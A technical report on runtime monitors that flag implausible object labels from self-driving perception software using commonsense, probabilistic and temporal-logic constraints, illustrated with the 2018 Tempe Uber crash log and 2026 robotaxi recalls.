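# Runtime reasonableness monitors for autonomous-vehicle perception: detecting implausible object labels with commonsense constraints

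## Object labels, and what makes one implausible

A reasonableness monitor is a program that runs alongside a self-driving vehicle's perception software and checks the software's object labels against everyday knowledge. When the software reports a pedestrian four metres long, or a mailbox crossing the street, the monitor flags the report and gives a reason. Leilani Gilpin proposed the idea for machines in general in *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018). In her proposal, each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours do, and a failure to find an explanation is evidence that a part has broken down or been subverted, or that communication has failed. An obvious part to check in a self-driving vehicle is the perception software, which turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of objects with labels, sizes, positions and speeds.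 A label is an object's class name, such as "pedestrian" or "traffic cone".

### From sensor data to the brakes

Suppose a person is walking toward a crosswalk as a self-driving car running Autoware approaches. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example because it has public documentation for each step between the sensors and the planner. According to its *Perception* page, the perception module receives a cloud of distance points from the lidars, camera images, a map of the lanes, the car's own position and speed and, in some configurations, objects from radar.

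A detector processes this data frame by frame and draws a box around the person. Each detection has a position, a size, and a label with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Autoware's *reference implementation* defines tracking as associating detections across successive frames. The resulting record, called a track, contains the person's history across those frames.

The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, then gets a message with one entry per object. Each entry holds an identity number, the probability that the object exists, one or more labels with a probability for each, the position, velocity and acceleration, the dimensions, and a set of predicted paths. Autoware has twelve labels, including CAR, PEDESTRIAN, ANIMAL, HAZARD and UNKNOWN, but none specifically for traffic cones.

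The label matters most for path prediction. In Autoware's *map_based_prediction* module, a car, bus or truck in a lane gets a path that follows the lane. A person gets a straight path, and a person moving toward a nearby crosswalk or standing beside it also gets a path to the far side. The person in the example therefore has a predicted path that crosses the autonomous car's path, so the car should slow down. If the detector had labeled the same box a car, the module would not have added the crossing path.

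How hard a vehicle should brake also depends on the label. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency braking system that must stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser rangefinder cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a forecasting model was given a car labeled "pedestrian", its forecast became much more uncertain. This can make the ego vehicle (the one whose perception is in question) suddenly change its planned route.

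A wrong label need not hide an obstacle from the planner. For plain obstacle avoidance, it may be enough to tell objects from empty space, as Salay and Czarnecki point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), and ordinary programmed code can do that. Autoware also sends the planner every lidar point that does not belong to the ground, whether or not the point has a label. But with a wrong label, the planner loses a good estimate of where the obstacle will be in a few seconds.

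### Why the monitor reads only the output

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another program's output while that program is in use, rather than before release. According to Ferreira and colleagues, a safety monitor also triggers corrective action and should be simple, because simplicity helps make it reliable.

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they check a neural network's inputs, its internal activity or its outputs. Training shapes a network's behaviour by adjusting millions of internal numbers, so even its developers cannot simply read off why it called a shape a truck. Monitoring the internal activity can reveal more about the cause of an error, but it often takes a lot of computing and requires access to the network. An output monitor needs neither the network's internals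 nor its training data. Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, built a monitor that uses only outputs because the system under test may be opaque or proprietary.

Output monitors have little evidence to work with. Many rely on the network's own confidence score, but networks tend to produce high scores for wrong answers in unfamiliar scenes, which Schotschneider and colleagues name as the main limit of the approach. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a monitor of this kind needs additional context. Commonsense knowledge can supply context that does not depend on the score, but applying it still depends on the rest of the output. A rule about height can only use the height that the perception module reports, so a sound rule will give the wrong result if the bounding box is wrong.

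### Kinds of commonsense constraint

A commonsense constraint is a rule most people would accept without special training. An implausible label is one that breaks such a rule, given the other information about the object. The rules fall roughly into these kinds:

- Who can perform an act. In Gilpin's rules, whatever moves must be alive or have something propelling it, so "a wall crossing the street" fails.
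- Size. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, to take an example from Salay and Czarnecki.
- Speed. Nobody on foot keeps pace with traffic at 60 kilometres an hour.
- Location and support. A human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin, and a traffic cone does not hang in mid-air.
- Labels that exclude each other. Nothing is both a car and a pedestrian, though before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 a test vehicle's software gave one woman with a bicycle several incompatible labels in turn.
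- Persistence over time. An object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames of a video, a rule that Ferreira and colleagues found in an earlier monitor for object detectors.
- Fit with the surroundings. A speed limit sign that reads 85 is suspect in a city, as *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) observes. If a traffic light is red, the vehicles in its lane should be standing, according to *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025), so a lane of moving cars counts against the label "red".

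Hardly any of these constraints hold without exception. For example, trees do not move by themselves, but a storm can blow one toward a car, and Gilpin's monitor has to accept a report of a moving tree as reasonable in that case.

Persistence is awkward to use in practice, though it looks like the safest rule on the list. Ivanovic and colleagues examined the Lyft Level 5 dataset, 1,118 hours of driving data from Palo Alto, and found that 2.1% of all road users changed their most probable label while under observation. Most of the switches were to or from "unknown", but about 14,500 road users switched between two known classes. Taking a majority vote over the last half second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so most of the wrong labels were not momentary. A persistence rule can detect that a label has changed, but not whether the old or the new label was right.

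### Plausible is not the same as right

A label can be plausible or implausible, and it can be right or wrong, and all four combinations occur.

An object label is ordinarily both plausible and correct. In the slides *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin gives an example from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, in which a box 1.64 metres tall and a little over 0.6 metres wide is labelled "adult pedestrian". The monitor accepts the label because the box is about the right size for an adult, and adults do walk in streets.

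The monitor exists to catch labels that are both implausible and wrong. In one example from the Lyft data, the software labelled a nearby car in the middle of an intersection as a pedestrian. If the bounding box keeps the dimensions of a car, a size rule catches the error.

Some wrong labels break no constraint, and this report calls them plausible errors. A motorcycle labelled "bicycle" is one example, since it is about the right size, is on the road and has a rider. Ivanovic and colleagues found this sort of confusion in a perception system running in production in Tokyo. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, staged another plausible error in a German parking lot, where they fixed a poster of a car to a box and drove a test vehicle toward it. The camera-based detector labelled the poster a truck. A truck ahead on the road breaks no constraint unless the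 monitor also receives the object's size and that size is wrong for a truck. A second detector, working from lidar, exposed the error by assigning the box to no vehicle class, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) argues for such comparisons in general, because a monitor confined to one module ignores evidence from the others. Some plausible errors are harmless. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as it would have with the correct label.

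Some implausible labels are correct. Gilpin's slides show a truck carrying real traffic lights, which do not normally travel down the road. A monitor that flags the label is, strictly speaking, mistaken, but a planner that obeyed the lights would make a worse mistake, so an explanation that they are unlit and moving at the speed of the truck is useful. A person lying in the road is a more dangerous example. Aslam and colleagues also tested this case, using a different kind of monitor that detects camera images unlike the training data. It flagged the person and the car correctly stopped. A commonsense rule that pedestrians are upright would also flag the person, but it would do harm if the vehicle discarded flagged objects.

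### Counting the monitor's errors

A false alarm is a correct label that the monitor flags. A miss is a wrong label that it passes. Two ratios summarise how a monitor does on a set of labels:

- precision = wrong labels flagged ÷ all labels flagged
- recall = wrong labels flagged ÷ all wrong labels

Because wrong labels are rare, a monitor that flags few correct labels can still raise more false alarms than justified flags. The Tokyo system chose the right class 96.8% of the time on a hand-labelled test set. At that rate, 10,000 labels include 320 wrong ones. Suppose a monitor flags half of these and 2% of the correct labels. It raises 160 justified flags and about 194 false alarms, so its recall is 50% and its precision is 45%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 96.8%.

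Plausible errors also limit recall. If only 100 of the 320 wrong labels break any constraint, recall can't exceed 31%, even with perfect rules applied without error. A test in which every wrong label is implausible removes that limit, so its recall figure will be a poor guide to recall on a real detector's errors.

### Noise and unfamiliarity

A label can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), for instance when the road differs from the training data. The nuScenes adult above returned only five lidar points, and more training can't add detail to them. More training data does help with epistemic uncertainty. After Aslam and colleagues retrained their model on the recording of the person lying down, it recognised a pedestrian on the second encounter and the monitor raised no alert.

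A single confidence score does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and often reflects neither. Classifiers usually compute it with softmax, a function that rescales the network's raw scores so that they add up to 1. Ferreira and colleagues stress that softmax is a normalisation and was never meant to produce meaningful probabilities. In the Lyft data, the most likely label had a probability above 90% on average, despite the label switches. Other methods give better estimates. One in Ferreira and colleagues' survey measures aleatoric uncertainty by carrying the sensor's known noise through the network, and epistemic uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. These repeated runs may take too long for a moving car.

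Commonsense constraints don't require an estimate of measurement noise or of how unfamiliar an object is, but both can affect their results. Noise in a measured height or speed can put the value outside the limits for a correct label and cause a false alarm. The classifier may give an unfamiliar object the closest known label, which may well be plausible, so the constraints would not flag the error.

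### What the safety standards assume

Vehicle software already uses plausibility checks on its output. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of automotive electronics, lists "plausibility check" among six mechanisms for detecting software errors, alongside range checks and external monitoring. In conventional code, this means comparing a value with a model of the expected behaviour or with a second signal, such as the reading from another sensor on the same pedal, when someone has already specified how the two should relate.

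Nobody can write a complete specification for perception. ISO 26262 assumes full written requirements against which engineers verify each stage of development, and Salay and Czarnecki ask what the requirement for recognising a pedestrian would be. They argue that human categories need examples as well as rules. By their count, which gives more weight to the methods the standard recommends most strongly, about half of its verification and testing methods no longer apply without a specification. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system as designed is not good enough. This includes a network that mislabels a person lying in the road, since no part of the network has broken. Yet Aslam and colleagues hold that this standard also presupposes exhaustive and well-defined requirements.

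Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, which are rules that every output must satisfy but that do not fully determine the output. One example is "a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall", which a monitor can check while the car drives. They also show that the approach has trouble with rules such as "anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian". This rule defines one hard-to-define concept using four more, and a program would have to detect the body parts before it could apply the rule. Rules about height, speed and position are far easier to run in a vehicle because the perception module already reports those quantities.

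## Crashes and incidents in which vehicles misread a scene

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, obtained the software's log, which shows to a tenth of a second how the perception module labelled her. The log appears in the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

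The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), on a dry road with street lighting and no crosswalk nearby. The operator behind the wheel was there to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show.

### The labels, moment by moment

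Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The distances in the table are estimates based on the logged speeds. The last column is based on a simple hypothetical check that compares each new label with the object's earlier labels.

| Seconds to impact | Metres left | Label | Predicted path | What the check could flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
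| 5.6 | 110 | vehicle (from radar) | none | nothing, with only one label so far |
| 5.2 | 100 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary | a first change |
| 4.2 | 80 | vehicle | stationary | a second change, back to the first label |
| 3.9 | 75 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | nothing new |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 70 to 50 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | stationary, or along the left lane | repeated changes within about a second |
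| 2.6 | 50 | bicycle | stationary | the first clash between two known classes |
| 2.5 | 45 | bicycle | along the left lane | nothing new |
| 1.5 | 25 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's way | a change, now for an object in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 20 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its way | another change |
| 0.2 | under 5 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its way | nothing new |

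The software never labeled her a pedestrian. It tracked her for more than five seconds and for most of that time predicted that she would stay out of the SUV's path.

Gilpin worked from the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018. In that report, the system first detected the object about 6 seconds before impact, labeled it an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed emergency braking. The final report changes the times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds, gives "vehicle" as the first label, and shows the labels going back and forth. These reversals matter more for designing a consistency check than the small differences in timing. The three labels in the preliminary report might have come from a classifier settling on an answer as the object got closer, but the final report shows that the classifier was still unsettled 1.5 seconds before impact,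 when it returned to "other".

### How a new label discarded the track

The software predicted an object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its tracking history. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

When the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's tracking history. She had been walking steadily across the road from left to right, but after most label changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV, instead of crossing it.

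The correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's design gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could predict a crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only if it continuously detected that person and labeled them a pedestrian. NTSB investigators also attribute the failure to label her a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk, since the design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. A commonsense constraint can contain the same mistake. If the software had labeled her a pedestrian, a rule that pedestrians cross at crosswalks would have counted against that correct label.

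### What a check could have flagged, and when

When the check can flag a conflict depends on how it treats "other". If "other" counts as a label like the rest, the second label change comes 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car is about 80 metres away. If "other" only means that the software has not yet classified the object, there is no conflict until "bicycle" replaces "vehicle" at 2.6 seconds. Counting "other" as a label gains 1.6 seconds but raises many more flags, because most of the label changes that Ivanovic and colleagues found in the Lyft data were to or from "unknown".

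The check also requires linking the labels to one object. At 5.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software treated the lidar detection as a new object. A monitor that relied on the software's tracks could then have received a series of short-lived objects, each with a consistent label. To detect the conflict, it would have had to keep its own record of positions and match detections that lay close together.

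Such a record would have allowed a better test than counting labels. The label was stable at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, so a consistency check had nothing new to flag, but the predicted path was wrong. A rule that vehicles and bicycles don't move sideways across lanes, applied to the sequence of positions, would have counted against both labels even if the software had kept only one of them.

None of the logged labels was correct. At most, a monitor could have determined that the software had failed to identify the object and that the predicted path was therefore unreliable. That may be enough for a planner with a rule to slow down for an unidentified object moving toward the vehicle's lane.

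### From a flag to the brakes

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a full stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, not counting computing delay. If a flag had triggered braking immediately, one raised 4.2 seconds before impact would have left nearly two seconds to spare, and one at 2.6 seconds would have left less than half a second. By 1.5 seconds, the SUV could no longer have stopped in time within those limits.

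But a flag would have gone into a system designed to delay hard braking. When avoiding a collision required braking beyond either limit, the software held off braking for one second or until the operator took over, a delay Uber called action suppression. During the delay, the software verified the hazard and looked for another path but did not alert the operator. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

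In Tempe, action suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The software would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. Tempe police judged that the SUV could have decelerated at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on, which was almost exactly the distance left when action suppression began.

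The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't prioritize between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Volvo's pedestrian function was also rated only up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed for most of the approach. Still, the results suggest that a fairly simple system able to apply the brakes could have protected her better than a sophisticated monitor that couldn't.

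The monitor could have alerted the operator instead. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before, so an alert at 4.2 seconds would have come early in that glance. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and they named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. But she might well have learned to ignore alerts if she had already heard one for every label change that evening.

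After the crash, Uber addressed the consequences of label changes rather than how to detect them. The updated software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it applied the maximum allowed braking even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber also made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own software was driving. Keeping the history is arguably better than flagging its loss, because it doesn't require deciding which label is right.

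### The moon, a truck and a billboard

Drivers have documented milder errors in driver-assistance systems, in which the human remains responsible for the car. In 2021 a Tesla owner filmed the car repeatedly displaying a low yellow moon as an amber traffic light and trying to slow down. Another Tesla followed a truck carrying traffic lights, the same situation as in Gilpin's slides, and its display showed one light after another coming toward the car. In a third case, a Tesla braked for a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

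The moon incident is the only one of these in which the perception system clearly mislabelled an object, identifying the moon as a traffic light. A traffic light stands a few metres above a road junction and looks bigger as a car approaches, while the moon stays the same size. A monitor could therefore reject the label by checking a map for a junction or a few seconds of tracking history for a change in size.

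The lights on the truck were labeled correctly, but the car wrongly treated them as if they controlled traffic. The label "stop sign" was partly right for the billboard, because it described the image the camera saw but not the object at the roadside. A constraint on support would help here, since a working stop sign normally has its own post and stands where drivers have a reason to stop. There is less evidence for all three cases than for Tempe, because a driver's video can show the display and the car's behavior but not the underlying confidence scores or positions.

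### The 2026 recalls

Robotaxi companies have more recently had to report some of their cars' errors to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A company that finds a safety defect files a recall report. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually new software or a restriction on where the cars may go. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it blank in all three filings from May to July 2026, so readers have to infer the cause from the chronology and the remedy.

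In Waymo's first case, on 20 April 2026, an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It detected the water as potentially impassable, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept them away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. A label monitor would not have caught this failure, because the software identified the hazard correctly but did too little about it.

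The construction-zone incidents are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of them. In Phoenix in April, six cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Waymo does not specify whether the software failed to detect the signs, mislabelled them, or labelled them correctly without concluding that the ramp was closed. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether recognition failed, which a designer of monitors would want to know. The remedy covered both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority.

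Checking each label separately might not have revealed the error in the Bay Area. Each cone may have had the right label, size and position, but the closure was marked by the row as a whole. Catching the error requires a constraint on the scene, such as a rule that traffic does not pass through a line of cones. The monitor would also need the planned path, which the perception module does not output.

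By 29 June every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software, but more cars entered closed lanes that autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then changed the software again, and a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes closed with cones. Wilkins quotes the official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and the vehicle's response. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and there were no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide.

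In one of the November incidents, which involved no cones, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were creating a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that in this manoeuvre, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A driver who has never seen one can work out that passing is a bad idea. Neither Rivers nor Hogan reports how the software labelled the patrol car, but even a correct "police car" label would not have included the instruction to stay behind it.

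Waymo's second November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces it to a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. This could be a case for the persistence constraint, because an officer hidden from view is still there and the order to wait still applies. But the software could equally have kept track of the officer and let the instruction lapse. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

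On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, which Amazon owns, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene not yet cordoned off with cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote worker guided it backwards out of the scene. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) is more definite about perception, writing that the software may fail to detect the smoke. If so, this was a missed detection rather than a wrong label, and a monitor that checks only a list of labelled objects cannot catch a hazard missing from that list. A check on the sensors might do better, for example by detecting a sudden drop in their range.

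### How far case reports go

Of these cases, only the Tempe crash has a published sequence of labels. The sequence shows that software on a public road produced the kind of error that consistency checks target, and how that error spread from the label to the track, the predicted path and finally the brakes. Testers who insert artificial errors can model them on the real ones, which lasted for seconds, mostly alternated between a known class and "other", and never included the correct label.

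These cases don't show how often such errors occur. NTSB investigators list 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test vehicle in 33 of them, and the test vehicle hit something in only two. Label changes that ended harmlessly don't appear in such a list, however common they were. The recalls have the same gap. Waymo's two freeway recalls involve at least 24 entries into closed ramps or lanes, but the July filing gives no count of the closures that its cars handled properly. Zoox says the smoke incident is the only one of its kind in its experience, but with a fleet of 105 vehicles, that is weak evidence that such incidents are rare. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US auto safety official saw a "clear pattern" of driverless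 vehicles interfering with first responders, but that pattern includes many kinds of failure besides smoke.

A case report also cannot establish what a monitor would have prevented. That requires rerunning the scene with the monitor and making an assumption about how the vehicle responds to a flag. For Tempe, the rerun is possible in simulation. The monitor's flags on ordinary drives must also be counted, because a check sensitive enough to react 4.2 seconds before impact would also have run on the roughly 50,000 trips Uber's fleet had made over the Tempe route before the crash.

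## Theory: three ways to define an implausible label

How early a consistency check could have flagged the Tempe labels depends on whether "other" counts as a label. That choice is part of deciding what makes a label implausible.

An implausible label can be defined in three main ways. Under the no-support definition, a label is implausible if the monitor's knowledge does not imply that it is reasonable. Under the contradiction definition, it is implausible only if it breaks a stated constraint. Under the probability definition, it is implausible if it is too unlikely given the object's size, motion and surroundings. The label "pedestrian" is plausible under all three definitions for an adult-sized person on a crosswalk. The definitions disagree mostly on cases that the monitor's knowledge does not cover, which are common on public roads.

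### When the monitor doesn't know

Let K be the monitor's facts and rules, and F the perception module's report on one object, including its label. The two logical definitions are then:

- No support: the label is implausible if "reasonable" does not follow from K and F.
- Contradiction: the label is implausible if K and F contradict each other.

In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) in effect uses the no-support definition, although she describes a missing link as a contradiction. Her monitor searches ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts, for links between the things in a description and the categories that can take part in the action. No rule forbids pushing the wind, but the monitor rejects "a man pushes the wind" because it finds no link from "wind" to a person, animal, vehicle or object.

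Suppose a car's detector correctly labels a delivery robot, but nobody has added delivery robots to K. A no-support monitor flags the label when the robot crosses the street. A contradiction monitor accepts the label, but it would also accept "delivery robot" for an object the size of a bus until someone wrote a rule about size.

Mistakes in K also have opposite effects. A missing fact causes false alarms under the no-support definition, while a missing rule causes misses under the contradiction definition. A false fact can cause a miss under the no-support definition by supporting an implausible label. For example, Gilpin's monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet linked hamburgers to food and food to animals. Under the contradiction definition, a false rule causes false alarms.

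There is a decent argument for using the no-support definition in a vehicle, since objects missing from K may also be rare in the detector's training data. But Uber delayed hard braking because of false alarms, and a monitor that flags every object missing from K would produce many of them. The contradiction definition also makes flags easier to explain, because each one comes with the rule that the label broke.

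### Defaults and exceptions

The contradiction definition depends on having rules that hold, so exceptions are a problem for it. A mailbox can't cross a street, but in a hurricane it can. One remedy is a default rule, which applies unless there is evidence of an exception:

*If x is a mailbox, and nothing indicates that an outside force is moving x, conclude that x stays where it is.*

A new fact can remove a conclusion drawn from a default rule, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. Here, adding the fact that there is a hurricane removes the conclusion that the mailbox stays put, so the contradiction disappears too.

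Gilpin's monitor first treats "crosses" as moving under one's own power, which requires a person, an animal or a vehicle. When the description adds "in a hurricane", the monitor instead treats the act as an outside force propelling the object, which can happen to a mailbox. Gilpin entered the extreme conditions by hand, and her list of hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods does not cover a mailbox carried on the back of a flatbed truck.

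Every exception has drawbacks. The monitor needs evidence of the hurricane, which an ordinary list of detected objects does not contain. While the exception is in force, the monitor also will not flag a pedestrian who crosses the street labelled "mailbox", even though visibility is likely to be poor then.

A yes-or-no verdict is a crude way to judge plausibility, since a mailbox crossing the road is more plausible in a hurricane but still unusual. Gilpin writes that "reasonableness should be a score".

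### Plausibility as a probability

Bayes' rule provides such a score. Let c be the class named by the label, s the object's size, m its motion and k the context, such as the type of road. Then:

P(c | s, m, k) = P(s, m | c, k) × P(c | k) ÷ P(s, m | k)

The left side is the probability of the class given the object's size, motion and context. On the right, P(s, m | c, k) is how often objects of that class have this size and motion in this context, and P(c | k) is how common the class is there. The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all possible classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The monitor flags the label if the left side is below a chosen threshold.

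In this worked example, the detector has given the label "traffic cone" to a stationary object about 1.2 metres tall. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity there are only three classes.

| Class | Share of stationary objects, ordinary street | Share in a construction zone | Chance of this height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Pedestrian | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| Vehicle | 70% | 30% | 2% |

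On the ordinary street, the numerators are 0.0004 for a cone, 0.028 for a pedestrian and 0.014 for a vehicle. The probability of a cone is therefore 0.0004 ÷ 0.0424, or about 0.9%. In the construction zone it is 0.010 ÷ 0.036, or about 28%. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor flags the cone label on the street and passes it in the construction zone without a hand-written exception.

This calculation leaves out the detector's choice of "cone", which was based on the image. Suppose the detector gives that label to 95% of cones, 1% of pedestrians and 0.1% of vehicles. Multiplying each numerator by the matching rate raises the probability of a cone on the ordinary street from 0.9% to about 56%, so the monitor no longer flags the label. A designer must choose which probability to compare with the threshold. The larger one is based on more of the evidence, but it assumes that the detector's error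 rate is the same for pedestrians of every height. If the detector mistakes small children for cones more often than it does adults, 56% is too high.

Rare objects are also difficult to assess. A correctly labelled person in a wheelchair belongs to a small group and has an unusual height for a pedestrian, so both factors in the numerator are low. The formula cannot be applied to a class that never appears in the data until someone assigns that class a share.

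The next table applies all three definitions to the same reports. The logical monitors are given the facts that people, animals and vehicles can move themselves, that mailboxes can't, and that cones stand on roads. The probability monitor uses the 5% threshold and does not use the detector's choice of label.

| Reported object | No support | Contradiction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 1.7 m tall, walking | pass | pass | pass |
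| Mailbox crossing the street in calm weather | flag | flag | flag |
| Delivery robot crossing, not in the monitor's knowledge | flag | pass | depends on the assigned share |
| Traffic cone, 1.2 m tall, ordinary street | pass | pass | flag |
| "Bicycle" that is really a motorcycle | pass | pass | pass |

A single rule about cone height would change the contradiction verdict in the fourth row, but no such rule is available for the fifth.

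### Writing constraints about time

The examples so far concern a single moment, but the Tempe errors appeared as a sequence. Temporal logic can describe sequences because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Older versions suit a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure, but a camera frame can contain any number of objects.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), from 2018, solves this by letting a formula refer to every object in a frame and to each object's identity number, class and confidence. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) quote a typical rule that an object labeled a cyclist with probability above 0.7 should remain a cyclist with probability above 0.6 for the next five frames.

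TQTL cannot describe how objects overlap in space. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) add this ability with Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. STPL can express rules such as "every 3D bounding box contains at least one lidar point" or "objects do not teleport between frames". They cite the Tempe crash as a reason for wanting such rules. One of their requirements, which reads almost like a response to the crash, is that the software must assign a class to a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

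In STPL, the rule that a tracked object keeps a compatible label can take this form:

□ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. ((b = a ∧ F − x ≥ 1) ⇒ compatible(a, b))

where compatible(a, b) stands for C(a) = C(b) ∨ C(a) = 0 ∨ C(b) = 0. The symbols mean:

- □: always, that is, in the current frame and every later one.
- ∀a@x: for every object a in the frame, with the frame's number stored as x. The label of a remains the one it had in frame x.
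- ∀b: for every object b in the frame that the inner □ has reached.
- b = a: the two have the same identity number.
- F − x ≥ 1: at least one frame has passed since x, where F is the current frame number.
- C(a): the class of a, with 0 for an object that has no class yet.
- ∧, ∨ and ⇒: "and", "or" and "if … then".

In words, any two labels that an object has at different times must be the same, unless one of them is "unclassified".

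For example, a track might have five frames labelled vehicle, other, vehicle, other and bicycle, where "other" counts as class 0. The formula compares each frame with all later ones.

| Frame x | Label in x | Later labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vehicle | other, vehicle, other, bicycle | false, because of frame 4 |
| 1 | other | vehicle, other, bicycle | true |
| 2 | vehicle | other, bicycle | false, because of frame 4 |
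| 3 | other | bicycle | true |
| 4 | bicycle | none | true, with nothing left to compare |

The outer □ requires every row to be true, so the formula is false for this track. An online monitor would detect this at frame 4, when the label "bicycle" appears.

The formula checks labels beyond the next frame. This matters because every pair of neighbouring labels in the track includes an "other" and is therefore compatible. A rule that compared only consecutive frames would pass the whole sequence and miss a change from vehicle to bicycle with "other" in between.

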